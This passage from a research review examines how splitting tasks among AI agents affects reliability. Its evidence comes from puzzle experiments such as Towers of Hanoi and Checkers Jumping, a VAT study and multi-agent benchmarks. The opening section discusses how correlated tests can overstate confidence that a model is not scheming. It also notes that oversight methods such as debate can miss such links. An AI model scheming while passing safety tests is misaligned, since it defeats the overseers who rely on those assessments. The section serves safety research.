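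Now the model passes all ten tests. Someone who treats the tests as independent would give a scheming model a 0.55^10 chance of doing this, and would put the chance that the model is scheming at about 0.25%. The correct probability that a scheming model passes all ten is 0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1, or about 10%, which makes the chance of scheming 9.2%. This is 36 times as high as the first estimate, even though none of the papers contains a mistake.

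Ninety more papers of the same kind would only lower the chance of scheming to 9.1%. An experiment that cut the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1% would lower the chance of scheming to 1.1%, even with only the original ten papers.

A shared theory is fairly easy to spot, but other links between results are harder to see. Copies of one model share their training data and its gaps, and human reviewers share biases. Bowkis and colleagues add that three or more results can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent, so comparing papers two at a time can miss the connection.

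One remedy they mention comes from safety engineering, where analysts draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which. Another is to rely on fewer papers, which makes the links simpler but requires trust in whoever selects the papers. They argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, don't yet recombine correlated evidence well. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this because the estimator reports how the subclaims vary together, but it can only report links it can detect.

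Bowkis and colleagues also note that some subtasks will still need judgement, such as deciding how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. They accept that splitting a task helps if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true in alignment research is, in their view, an open question.

Nobody has measured how strongly such errors are correlated in practice, so the risk is real but its size is unknown. The risk matters more for safety assessments than for most agent work. Someone will probably notice a wrong median price when they try to buy the products, but a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

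### From good parts to a good whole

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a planner, a model with more than human ability, to divide hard tasks into subtasks that a human-level model can solve and judge. The planner then recombines the solutions, and a rule-based verifier checks whether the complete solution is correct. The planner's reward is the verifier's score plus the ratings of the parts. Nobody rates whether the complete solution is what people would want. Mai and colleagues explicitly assume that if the parts are what people would want, the complete solution will be too, and they call this part-to-complete generalization.

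Correct parts can still make a bad program, as in the example of an agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. One function asks a guest which restaurants they like, another finds a restaurant that suits everyone, and a third books a table. A sensible program asks all the guests, finds the overlap and makes one booking. A bad program uses the same three functions but books a table at every restaurant that any guest names, and only then looks for the overlap. With five guests who name three restaurants each, it could make fifteen bookings. Each function still works correctly, and a check that the group has a table at a restaurant everyone likes would also pass.

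Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how a planner may combine parts. In this example, a ban on loops inside other loops would have prevented the extra bookings. They also suggest having the human-level model judge a summary of the complete solution. Finally, they propose making subtasks about as hard as a person can understand and check, because simpler subtasks move more of the logic into the recombination, where nobody rates it. This goes against the advice to split as finely as possible. Mai and colleagues ran no experiments, and say researchers need to measure how far the assumption holds.

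Experiments on simpler questions show that a model can get each part right and still get the whole wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested models on two-step questions, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. Across four kinds of question, when GPT-4o got both steps right separately, it still got the whole question wrong 49% of the time. This share, called the compositionality gap, was 18% for o4-mini, a model of about the same age that reasons before answering. It was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

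Size helped less consistently. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, but the instruction-tuned 405-billion model did no better than the 70-billion one. These models are old, so the figures probably overstate the gap in the strongest current ones.

Small models can also answer each step of a question correctly and still get the whole question wrong. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions. The models answered nearly every step correctly on its own, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their first wording. A typical mistake was to stop halfway and give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models could name a person's friend and, when asked separately,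 give that friend's birthday. But for a held-out group of people, they almost never answered correctly when a single question asked for the birthday of the person's friend.

These results are evidence against testing a model on parts and then trusting it with the whole, but not against splitting the task into separate calls. If a program takes "Denmark" from one call and inserts it into a second prompt for the country's capital, the final answer is right whenever the model gets both steps right. The gap is a reason to have ordinary software combine the parts wherever the rule for combining them is simple enough to write down.

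A similar pattern appears in training. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weights model, by rewarding correct final answers. Some copies practised single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], where positions count from zero. Others practised sequences, such as making that insertion, deleting the first item and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Both groups had the same number of training steps.

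Training on whole sequences also maintained or improved accuracy on single operations. Training on single operations helped only slightly with sequences that repeated one operation, and hardly at all with sequences that alternated insertions and deletions. The difference was largest on tasks whose branches had to be merged. Every model did the single operations in these tasks almost perfectly, but the accuracy of models trained only on single operations fell to nearly zero on longer tasks. He et al. found the same asymmetry for alternating operations in two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

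They give two reasons. Errors compound, as in any long chain, and each operation starts from the output of earlier ones, which may look unlike anything in the single-operation exercises. Training on sequences carries over to single operations more easily, because a model can't reliably get a whole sequence right without doing the operations in it well. A sequence also gives more practice per training step than a single operation, which could explain part of the difference. The extra practice can't explain much of the result on merged branches, where the models had little left to learn about the single operations.

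Training on small problems can carry over to larger ones if the small problems already involve combining steps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models practised Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers, using only three or four numbers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles in at least one of 32 attempts, and models solved around 40% of six-number puzzles. Even a three-number puzzle requires choosing an order of operations, so the models had already practised combining steps.

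### Claims that more discussion can't settle

Agents that work on separate parts can also exchange results, and one agent's finding may settle a question that another couldn't answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) models this with the mathematics of error-correcting codes. These codes add checks to a message so that the receiver can work out missing bits from the ones that arrived. In the paper's model, the bits are subclaims that are true or false. An agent examines each subclaim and either correctly reports whether it is true or abstains. Other agents check small groups of subclaims, and a group passes only if every subclaim in it is true.

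The paper's example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic slip in step 3. The agents for steps 1 and 2 confirm their steps, while the agents for steps 3 and 4 abstain. A check on steps 1 and 4 passes, which shows that step 4 is valid. A check on steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are valid, the flaw must be in step 3. The network has therefore located an error that no single agent found. A passing check shows that every step in its group is valid, but a failing check identifies the flawed step only if all the other steps in the group are already known to be valid.

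Now suppose the agent for step 2 abstains as well. The failing check shows that step 2 or step 3 is wrong, but not which. The agents can't clear step 2 without knowing that step 3 is the flaw, which they could only know if they had already cleared step 2. The example has one more check, on steps 2, 3 and 4, which timed out. It wouldn't have helped, because it includes both doubtful steps and would have failed too.

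Steps 2 and 3 form a *stopping set*, a group of unresolved claims in which no available check can settle any member using only what is known outside the group. More messages can't change this, because a check would have to settle the first claim while the others were still unresolved, using only outside information. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that the claims left unresolved at the end are exactly the largest stopping set among the claims unresolved at the start.

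In the model, agents may abstain but never report anything false. This assumption is optimistic, because real agents also make confident mistakes, which can spread through the same messages. Even if every agent is truthful, some claims can stay unresolved, and more rounds of messages would use more resources without resolving them.

New evidence helps if it bears on the claims that are stuck. An agent that abstained might give an answer if rerun with more time. A new check on steps 1 and 2 would also work, because it would pass and clear step 2, and the check that had already failed would then identify step 3 as the flaw. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik show that adding checks at random can also break up every small stopping set. They find that the number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of such sets, as long as each random check has a reasonable chance of breaking any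 given one. In a large network that chance can be tiny, because most random checks don't touch the stuck claims.

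## Experiments on puzzles where every correct step is known

In some puzzles, making every move correctly guarantees a correct solution, because the solution is the sequence of moves. A simple program can check each move, and researchers can make the task longer by adding pieces without changing the rules. They can also put a winning strategy in the prompt, so that if the model fails, the failure is in carrying out the plan, not in thinking of one.

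Most of the experiments use two puzzles. Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

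Checkers Jumping has a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The two colors have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump forward into it over one checker of the other color, but it can't move backward. With one checker of each color, red slides, blue jumps over it and red slides again. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 120 for ten checkers a side.

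### The collapse reported in 2025

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) set off a public argument by reporting that the best reasoning models of the time failed at larger versions of Towers of Hanoi. The researchers asked models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for complete puzzle solutions in one response. All of them solved small puzzles but failed almost every time beyond a certain size. For Towers of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

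Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus mostly wrote, blamed the design of the experiments. One model had stopped partway through its list of moves, with a note that this was to keep the answer short. Another of the puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of people if the boat holds only three, and the models had scored zero on those cases. Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the moves. They nearly always produced a correct one for 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, in under 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but he ran only a few trials.

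Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles but kept their conclusion about Towers of Hanoi. They replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any length limit.

One way to test Lawsen's explanation is to split the task so that no single answer is long. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. On Towers of Hanoi, the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled with as few as four, mostly because they moved disks back and forth without making progress. But on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the model solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four. So Lawsen was right about River Crossing,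 but length limits don't fully explain the failures on Towers of Hanoi.

Individual moves must have become less reliable in the longer puzzles, because a constant error rate doesn't explain the failures. A first error around move 40 suggests that about one move in 40 was wrong. At that rate, a model would solve the 31-move puzzle with five disks only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time.

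### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with an even simpler task. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models did the first addition almost perfectly. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

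Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted an addition as correct if it followed from the previous total, right or wrong, so the drop wasn't caused by one wrong total making all later totals wrong. To find the cause, they edited the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more new mistakes the model made at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning*. A language model tends to continue patterns in its context, including patterns of mistakes.

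Larger models did better with a long history if it was correct, but errors in the history still affected them. Such errors did not affect versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three tests of practical agents, and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning. This estimate is less certain because nobody knows the correct step at each point in those tasks.

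Self-conditioning is a reason to give each subtask a fresh context. When Sinha and colleagues showed a model only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for more turns. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total, but a fresh context can't correct a total that is already wrong. Asking the models to recheck their work gave mixed results, and voting on each turn helped only slightly.

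Smaller steps were not always better. When Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many the model did per turn, Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma 3 12B did best with either very small or very large ones. All the turns were in one conversation, so this doesn't show how the models would do with separate calls.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single response. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions when it answered directly, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet could do 432 additions with at least 80% accuracy, and GPT-5 2,176. When the steps were this simple, there was little need to split a task for a strong 2025 model until it ran to thousands of steps.

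Splitting a task into separate calls doesn't help much if each call still contains the whole history. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 play Towers of Hanoi one move per call. The software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position each time, but each prompt also listed all the earlier moves and gave no strategy. Both models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They kept returning to earlier positions and often repeated the same moves from there. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact number of disks at which each model failed is uncertain.

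### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks by asking a model for one move per call. Their system, MAKER, made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering.

Each call received the rules, the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no other history. Under the strategy, if the previous move was not of the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk to the next peg, going from the third peg back to the first. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move of another disk. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to the next call.

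The system voted on every step until one answer led by three votes (k = 3). It discarded any response longer than 750 tokens and any in the wrong format, including positions that left out a disk or listed one twice. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that when the model's reasoning went wrong, it tended to write long, circular answers or get the format wrong.

The researchers chose the model and the voting margin before the main run by measuring error rates on a sample of steps. The rates stayed about the same as they added disks, unlike in the experiments where models wrote out whole solutions. Of the commercial models, o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini with voting was much cheaper overall. When gpt-4.1-mini gave answers of ordinary length, it got about one step in a thousand wrong. At that rate, a lead of three votes is enough for a million steps if errors are independent.

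The errors were nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, independent errors would have made the first two samples both wrong on one or two steps at most. The researchers found many more such steps when they included long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those responses barely changed the average error rate, because there were few of them, but it removed many of the coinciding errors.

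Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. With two equally likely answers, one would take nine rounds on average to lead by three, so the correct answer was probably not far ahead. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the list for the third peg began with 14 and ended with 2. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13, which was alone on the middle peg. In the wrong answers, the model read the list from the wrong end, took 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. It added disk 13 at one end of the list in some of these answers and at the other end in the rest, so the system split the wrong vote between two separate answers.

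The correct answer won, and it stayed ahead when Meyerson and colleagues later drew more samples. But if the model had misread that one position slightly more often, the whole run could have failed. MAKER checked only that every disk was present. A few lines of code could have rejected both wrong answers, since each left a larger disk on top of a smaller one.

The run shows that a small model can carry out a known plan for a million steps. The designers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they knew that a solver would need only the position and the previous move. Su and colleagues had also used one move per call, but they supplied no strategy, didn't use voting, and included the full history in every prompt. The two experiments also used different models, so they don't show which difference mattered most.

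### A few hard steps

Towers of Hanoi also suits voting unusually well, because no step is very hard. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (March 2026) compared it with Checkers Jumping. They tested o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both at low reasoning effort, and the reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Every prompt contained the strategy, and the models could not use tools.

The first experiment compared three arrangements. In one, the model wrote the whole solution in a single response. In another, called iterative restart, the model made as many moves as it could, and a new call continued from the position it had reached. In strict splitting, each call saw only the current position and made one move. Strict splitting generally did best, so isolating the steps helped more than just keeping the context short.

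GPT-5.2 was an exception, doing better on the larger checkers puzzles with restarts than with strict splitting. Pushkin and Abbé think this is because some moves are hard for it only when they come first in a response. With restarts, the model can begin at an easy position and get the hard move right later in the same response.

In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. This happened to o4-mini with 12 or more checkers a side, and to GPT-5.2 with 15. Pushkin and Abbé call this a *no-recovery bottleneck*. In strict splitting, each call continues from the position it receives, so a single wrong move ruins the rest of the solution. Voting doesn't help when the wrong answer is the most common one.

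They then tested their own method, LEAD, and strict splitting with voting, which used the same three-vote lead as MAKER. The table gives the percentage of runs that solved Checkers Jumping. This comparison did not include DeepSeek.

| Model | Checkers a side | Moves | Strict splitting | Splitting with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
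| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the puzzle at 14 or 16 checkers a side, but never at 15 or 17. Its success depended less on the number of moves than on whether the puzzle at that size included a step the model usually got wrong. This also explains why gpt-4.1-mini could make a million correct moves in one puzzle while o4-mini, with the same voting margin, never completed 195 moves in another.

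The hard steps were largely different for each model. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models could therefore help, but they didn't test this.

Most of the errors on the hardest steps were miscounts. When a move added a checker to a long row of the same color, o4-mini tended to leave out a red one and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. The board then had the wrong number of cells, so a program could have caught the error by counting them. MAKER's format test made this check for disks, but the voting system in the table discarded no votes. The comparison shows a weakness of voting without such a check, which would probably have removed many of the wrong votes.

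### Looking ahead before making a move

LEAD stands for Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition. It keeps the one-move steps but lets the model see more of the solution when a step looks doubtful:

1. The model predicts the next move several times from the current position alone. The number of predictions equals the number of checkers a side, so there are 13 in a puzzle with 13 a side.
2. If all the predictions agree, the system makes that move.
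3. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves from the current position, and another eight from the position one move earlier. The system samples the second sequence again until its first move matches the one already made.
4. Each sequence counts as one vote for the move it contains at the current point.
5. The system repeats the last two steps until one answer leads by three votes, then makes that move.

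Writing out later moves can help the model detect that an earlier one leads to a dead end. Starting one move back also helps, because a step that the model gets wrong at the start of a response may be easy when it comes second. GPT-5.2 in particular tended to keep predicting correct moves once its first was right, which is a benefit of self-conditioning.

Pushkin and Abbé tested each part by removing it. With 13 checkers a side, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% to 28% when the sequences stopped at the current move, and to 0% when every sequence started from the current position. Removing the requirement to sample until the sequence matched the earlier move lowered the rate only to 52%.

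This accuracy takes many more tokens than voting does. On the same puzzle, o4-mini used about 1.5 million tokens per solution with voting and 7 million with LEAD. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers a side, voting used 2.1 million and LEAD used 43.5 million, or roughly 135,000 per move. The two methods weren't compared at equal token counts, but more votes wouldn't have helped on the hard steps. Where voting already worked, LEAD could do worse, as it did for Qwen3 with 14 checkers a side.

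LEAD also depends on disagreement between predictions to identify a hard step. If a model is wrong 95% of the time on some step, 17 predictions will all be wrong about 42% of the time, and if they all contain the same mistake, the system accepts it without looking ahead. For this reason, Pushkin and Abbé expected GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 to have almost no successes on their largest puzzles, so they used 70 predictions per step there. They could see the problem because they had measured the error rate on every step against known answers, which someone running an agent on a new task usually can't do.

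### What puzzles leave out

Lawsen objected that a short program solves these puzzles. Meyerson and colleagues agree, but they were using the puzzle to test whether a system of language models can complete very many steps. Shojaee and colleagues compare the puzzles to a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and using software would defeat the purpose. Both replies justify the puzzles as tests, but neither justifies using a million model calls for a procedure that could be written as code.

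Sinha and colleagues point out that many steps in real tasks are too fuzzy to program. These are the steps that need a language model, and they are the least like puzzle moves because no simulator can check the answer. Real tasks may also have several good plans, so a solver can depart from the plan it was given and still succeed. In many tasks, such as fixing an unfamiliar bug, nobody knows the steps in advance.

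The puzzles provide little evidence about how to choose a decomposition either. People decided in advance that one move would be one step, except in a small trial where MAKER's designers let models divide multiplication problems themselves. One move per step may not have been the best choice for Checkers Jumping, where each step involves both choosing a move and writing out the new board. Pushkin and Abbé tested these parts separately with o4-mini and found that writing out the board held the model back. They had ruled out tools to study what models can do alone, but an agent builder could let the model choose the move and have ordinary software update the board.

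## Experiments on practical agent tasks

Most practical tasks have no list of correct moves, so researchers usually judge a split by comparing the final results of whole systems, which tend to differ in several ways at once. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, gives the example of a research system that Anthropic described in 2025. A lead agent handed work to subagents, and together they beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test but used many times as many tokens. The gain could have come from the split, the extra computation or both.

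A fair comparison keeps the model, tools, task instructions and checks the same, and changes only how the work is divided. It also needs a *matched budget*, meaning the divided and undivided systems may use the same number of tokens or amount of money. If a split system uses six times as many tokens as a single call, it would be fairer to compare it with six calls and a vote among their answers.

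Token counts alone don't show whether a split is worthwhile. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that on software development tasks, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, while total tokens kept rising as agents were added. The low figure per agent may only mean that each agent did less, and it doesn't show whether the software was better.

Each system also has to run several times, because agents' results vary a lot between runs. *MiroFlow* (Su, Xing and colleagues, 2026) traces this variation to random differences in search results, lost connections, badly formatted output and models that misread error messages from their tools.

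### A tax task with one to five workers

Santos, an independent researcher, ran the cleanest of these comparisons in August 2026. The task, working out the value-added tax (VAT) on a sale, has five subtasks: classify the goods or services, determine which country's rules apply, look up the rate, check for an exemption, and decide whether the supplier or the customer owes the tax. The customer owes it in some sales between businesses in different countries, an arrangement called reverse charge. Santos got the correct answer to every subtask from a program that applied simplified rules to 40 invented sales.

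The model was always Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models from 2025. Ordinary software passed the subtasks to the workers in order, checked the format and consistency of each record, and asked for a retry if a check failed. Santos changed only how many workers shared the five subtasks:

- One worker did all five.
- Two workers divided them after the second subtask.
- Three workers handled classification, the choice of country, and the last three subtasks.
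- Five workers did one each.

Santos also tested a single agent without the coordinating software. Santos ran each case five times in every setting, for a total of 4,400 runs including the tests of budgets and failures. The last column of the table shows the results when Santos replaced one record in each case with a false one.

| Setting | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Median time | Accuracy with a false record |
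|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no coordinating software | 75.5% | 11,899 | 11.8 s | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 11,317 | 12.1 s | 40.5% |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 | 15.8 s | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 | 16.7 s | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 | 18.4 s | 31.0% |

The two middle settings did best, but the evidence that a middle setting is best is weak. Santos had decided in advance that at least one of them would have to clearly beat both one worker and five. They beat one worker by 11 points but five workers by only 6, or 12 runs out of 200. The 95% confidence interval for the 6-point lead included zero, so the planned test failed. The 11-point lead was not significant either after Santos corrected for testing several hypotheses. He estimates that settling the question would take about 90 cases.

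With one worker, the first error was in the choice of country in 23 of the 56 wrong results, compared with none of the wrong results with two workers. With five, the first error was in the last subtask in 39 of the 46 wrong results. In that subtask, one worker had to reconcile records that four others had written. Splitting the task therefore removed errors near the start and added some at the end.

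The best number of workers also depended on the kind of sale. One worker got 96% of domestic sales right and two workers got 84%. On sales between businesses in different countries, one worker got 70% right, three workers got 92%, and five got 62%.

To match token budgets, Santos gave the single agent a longer description of its role, three worked examples and an instruction to use a scratchpad. This brought its token use to within 10% of that of the two workers. The single agent then got 76.5% right, 6.5 points below the two workers, with an interval from 16.5 points below to 2.5 points above. This result doesn't rule out that the two workers did better because of their larger budget. The extra tokens improved the single agent's score by only one point, but a longer prompt is only one way to use them.

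In the first version of the experiment, Santos mistakenly left the invoice amounts out of the last worker's input, which showed how easily a split can lose information. Some earlier workers happened to repeat the amounts in their records, but this didn't happen in the two-worker setting, so every case there that needed the amounts failed. Santos corrected the input and reran the main experiment.

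### What a retry can fix

Santos also caused failures on purpose. In one test, the worker responsible for a chosen subtask timed out. In another, the tool for looking up tax rates failed once and then recovered. Retries dealt with both failures however finely the task was split, but a timeout wasted less work when the split was finer, which is the advantage Simon's watchmaker Hora had. A timeout used about 21,800 extra tokens with one worker, about 4,500 with two or three, and none with five.

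But accuracy with one worker rose to 88% after a timeout, the highest figure in the study. Santos attributes this to the worker redoing the whole task, in effect about two extra times, and the software keeping a result that passed its checks. This took about 33,000 tokens per case, more than twice as many as any split setting used when there were no failures. This wasn't a matched comparison either, but it suggests that an undivided agent should get several attempts, not just a longer prompt, before anyone concludes that splitting is better.

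Retries didn't help against the false record. Its content was wrong, but it passed the checks because it had the right format and cited a real rule. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with one worker, 48.5 with two or three, and 46 with five. The five-worker setting still ended with the lowest accuracy.

The split settings did worse because later workers treated a checked record as fact. Suppose the false record lists a sale from Germany to a French company as domestic. The next worker looks up the German rate, and the last one charges German tax. Each record agrees with the one before it, so a consistency check finds nothing wrong. A worker doing the whole task can see both countries, but in the split settings, workers after the choice of country didn't receive that information directly.

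In the settings with coordinating software, retries replaced the false record in about 78% of runs. Often the replacement was also wrong, or it came after later workers had already used the false record. The single agent without this software lost only 19.5 points, but the comparison isn't fair because Santos inserted the false record after the agent had written all the others, so it couldn't affect them.

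### Teams of agents on six kinds of task

The VAT study varied the split within one task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the same arrangements across six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, so the revised study covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement.

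They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, normally with three workers. In a centralized team, an orchestrator divides the task among the workers and combines their results. This design is the closest of the four to decomposition. In a decentralized team, the agents discuss the task over several rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also message each other. In an independent team, the agents have no contact, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.

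The table gives average success rates for three of these arrangements, rounded to whole percentages.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralized team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Workbench | Office work with 16 tools | 63 | 62 | 56 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on many web pages | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 17 |
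| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Terminal-Bench | Working at a command line | 34 | 28 | 35 |

The average effect across all tasks and teams was close to zero (−0.3%), but the effect differed greatly between tasks. Every kind of team did much better than a single agent on Finance Agent and much worse on PlanCraft. Decentralized teams did slightly better than a single agent on Workbench and BrowseComp-Plus. The results for bug fixing and command-line work are less certain, because Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each.

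Splitting the work improved results in financial analysis because the parts are largely independent. One worker can read a company's filings while another follows regulatory news and a third studies the company's operations, and the orchestrator needs only their findings. A single agent did these searches one after another and often stopped before covering enough.

The PlanCraft tasks involved little work to divide. A single agent made a diorite wall in three actions: it looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was useful. The team used much of its budget on messages about the task.

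Kim and colleagues write that all the systems had the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per task, but their other figures seem inconsistent with this. Overall, centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens. A single agent was also limited to 10 turns, while the three workers in a centralized team could take 45 between them.

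Any extra computation the teams had would have helped them, so their losses on PlanCraft are more convincing than their gains on Finance Agent. Some of those gains might disappear if a single agent were allowed to search for longer.

### How errors spread in a team

This study's "error amplification" factor, its most easily misread figure, estimates from the text of each run how much extra work coordination failures caused. With a single agent counted as 1, the factor is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. This doesn't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed on about half the tasks. The teams failed on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

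The ranking is still plausible, because an orchestrator compares the workers' results before using them, while independent agents have no such check. Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams left out previously established facts at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. Misread messages and conflicts over who should do what occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, which communicate more, and 1.8% in centralized ones. In the statistical model, the amplification factor did not by itself help predict success once the other measurements were included.

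### Long and short tasks on a phone

*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that splitting produced a large gain on tasks that have to be done in order. The paper's system, Minitap, operates Android phones. One agent plans a list of subgoals, another tracks them, a third captures the state of the screen, a fourth decides what to do, and a fifth turns that decision into taps and typing. The main model was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

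They tested it on 90 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark in which agents use ordinary apps such as calendars and expense trackers. The full system completed 79.4% of them. When one agent did all five jobs with nearly all the same checks and memory, the rate fell to 53.3%. The difference of 26.1 points has a 95% interval from 16.7 to 35.6, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Removing any other single component made no significant difference.

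The undivided agent scored higher, however, on a second benchmark, MobileMiniWoB++, whose tasks are short interactions with simple web pages, such as filling in a form. It completed 78.2% of 62 tasks, compared with 70.2% for the full system, although this difference could be due to chance. The full system also cost more, at $0.63 per task compared with $0.38.

Favreau and colleagues tested a system they had built themselves, and they didn't match the cost per task. They designed the system around the split, so the undivided version may not be the best single agent someone could build with the same model.

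The reason for the 26-point gain isn't clear. The researchers chose the design partly because they expected planning notes and records of past actions to clutter a single agent's context. To check this, they had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 label the causes of 105 failed runs by a simpler single agent that also lacked the extra checks, and one of the researchers settled disagreements. No failure was put down to a cluttered context. In 10 runs the agent lost track of which steps it had finished, in 20 it kept repeating a failed action, and in 31 it misread the screen or chose the wrong thing on it. A list of subgoals could plausibly help with the first two problems, but the experiment didn't test the planner separately.

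### The price of a separate plan

*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how splitting shorter tasks affected the scores and token use of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model wrote out its solution in one call. In planned execution, it first listed the subtasks and then carried out each one in a new call. The plan was either a fixed sequence or a graph showing which subtasks depended on which. The table gives the score, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

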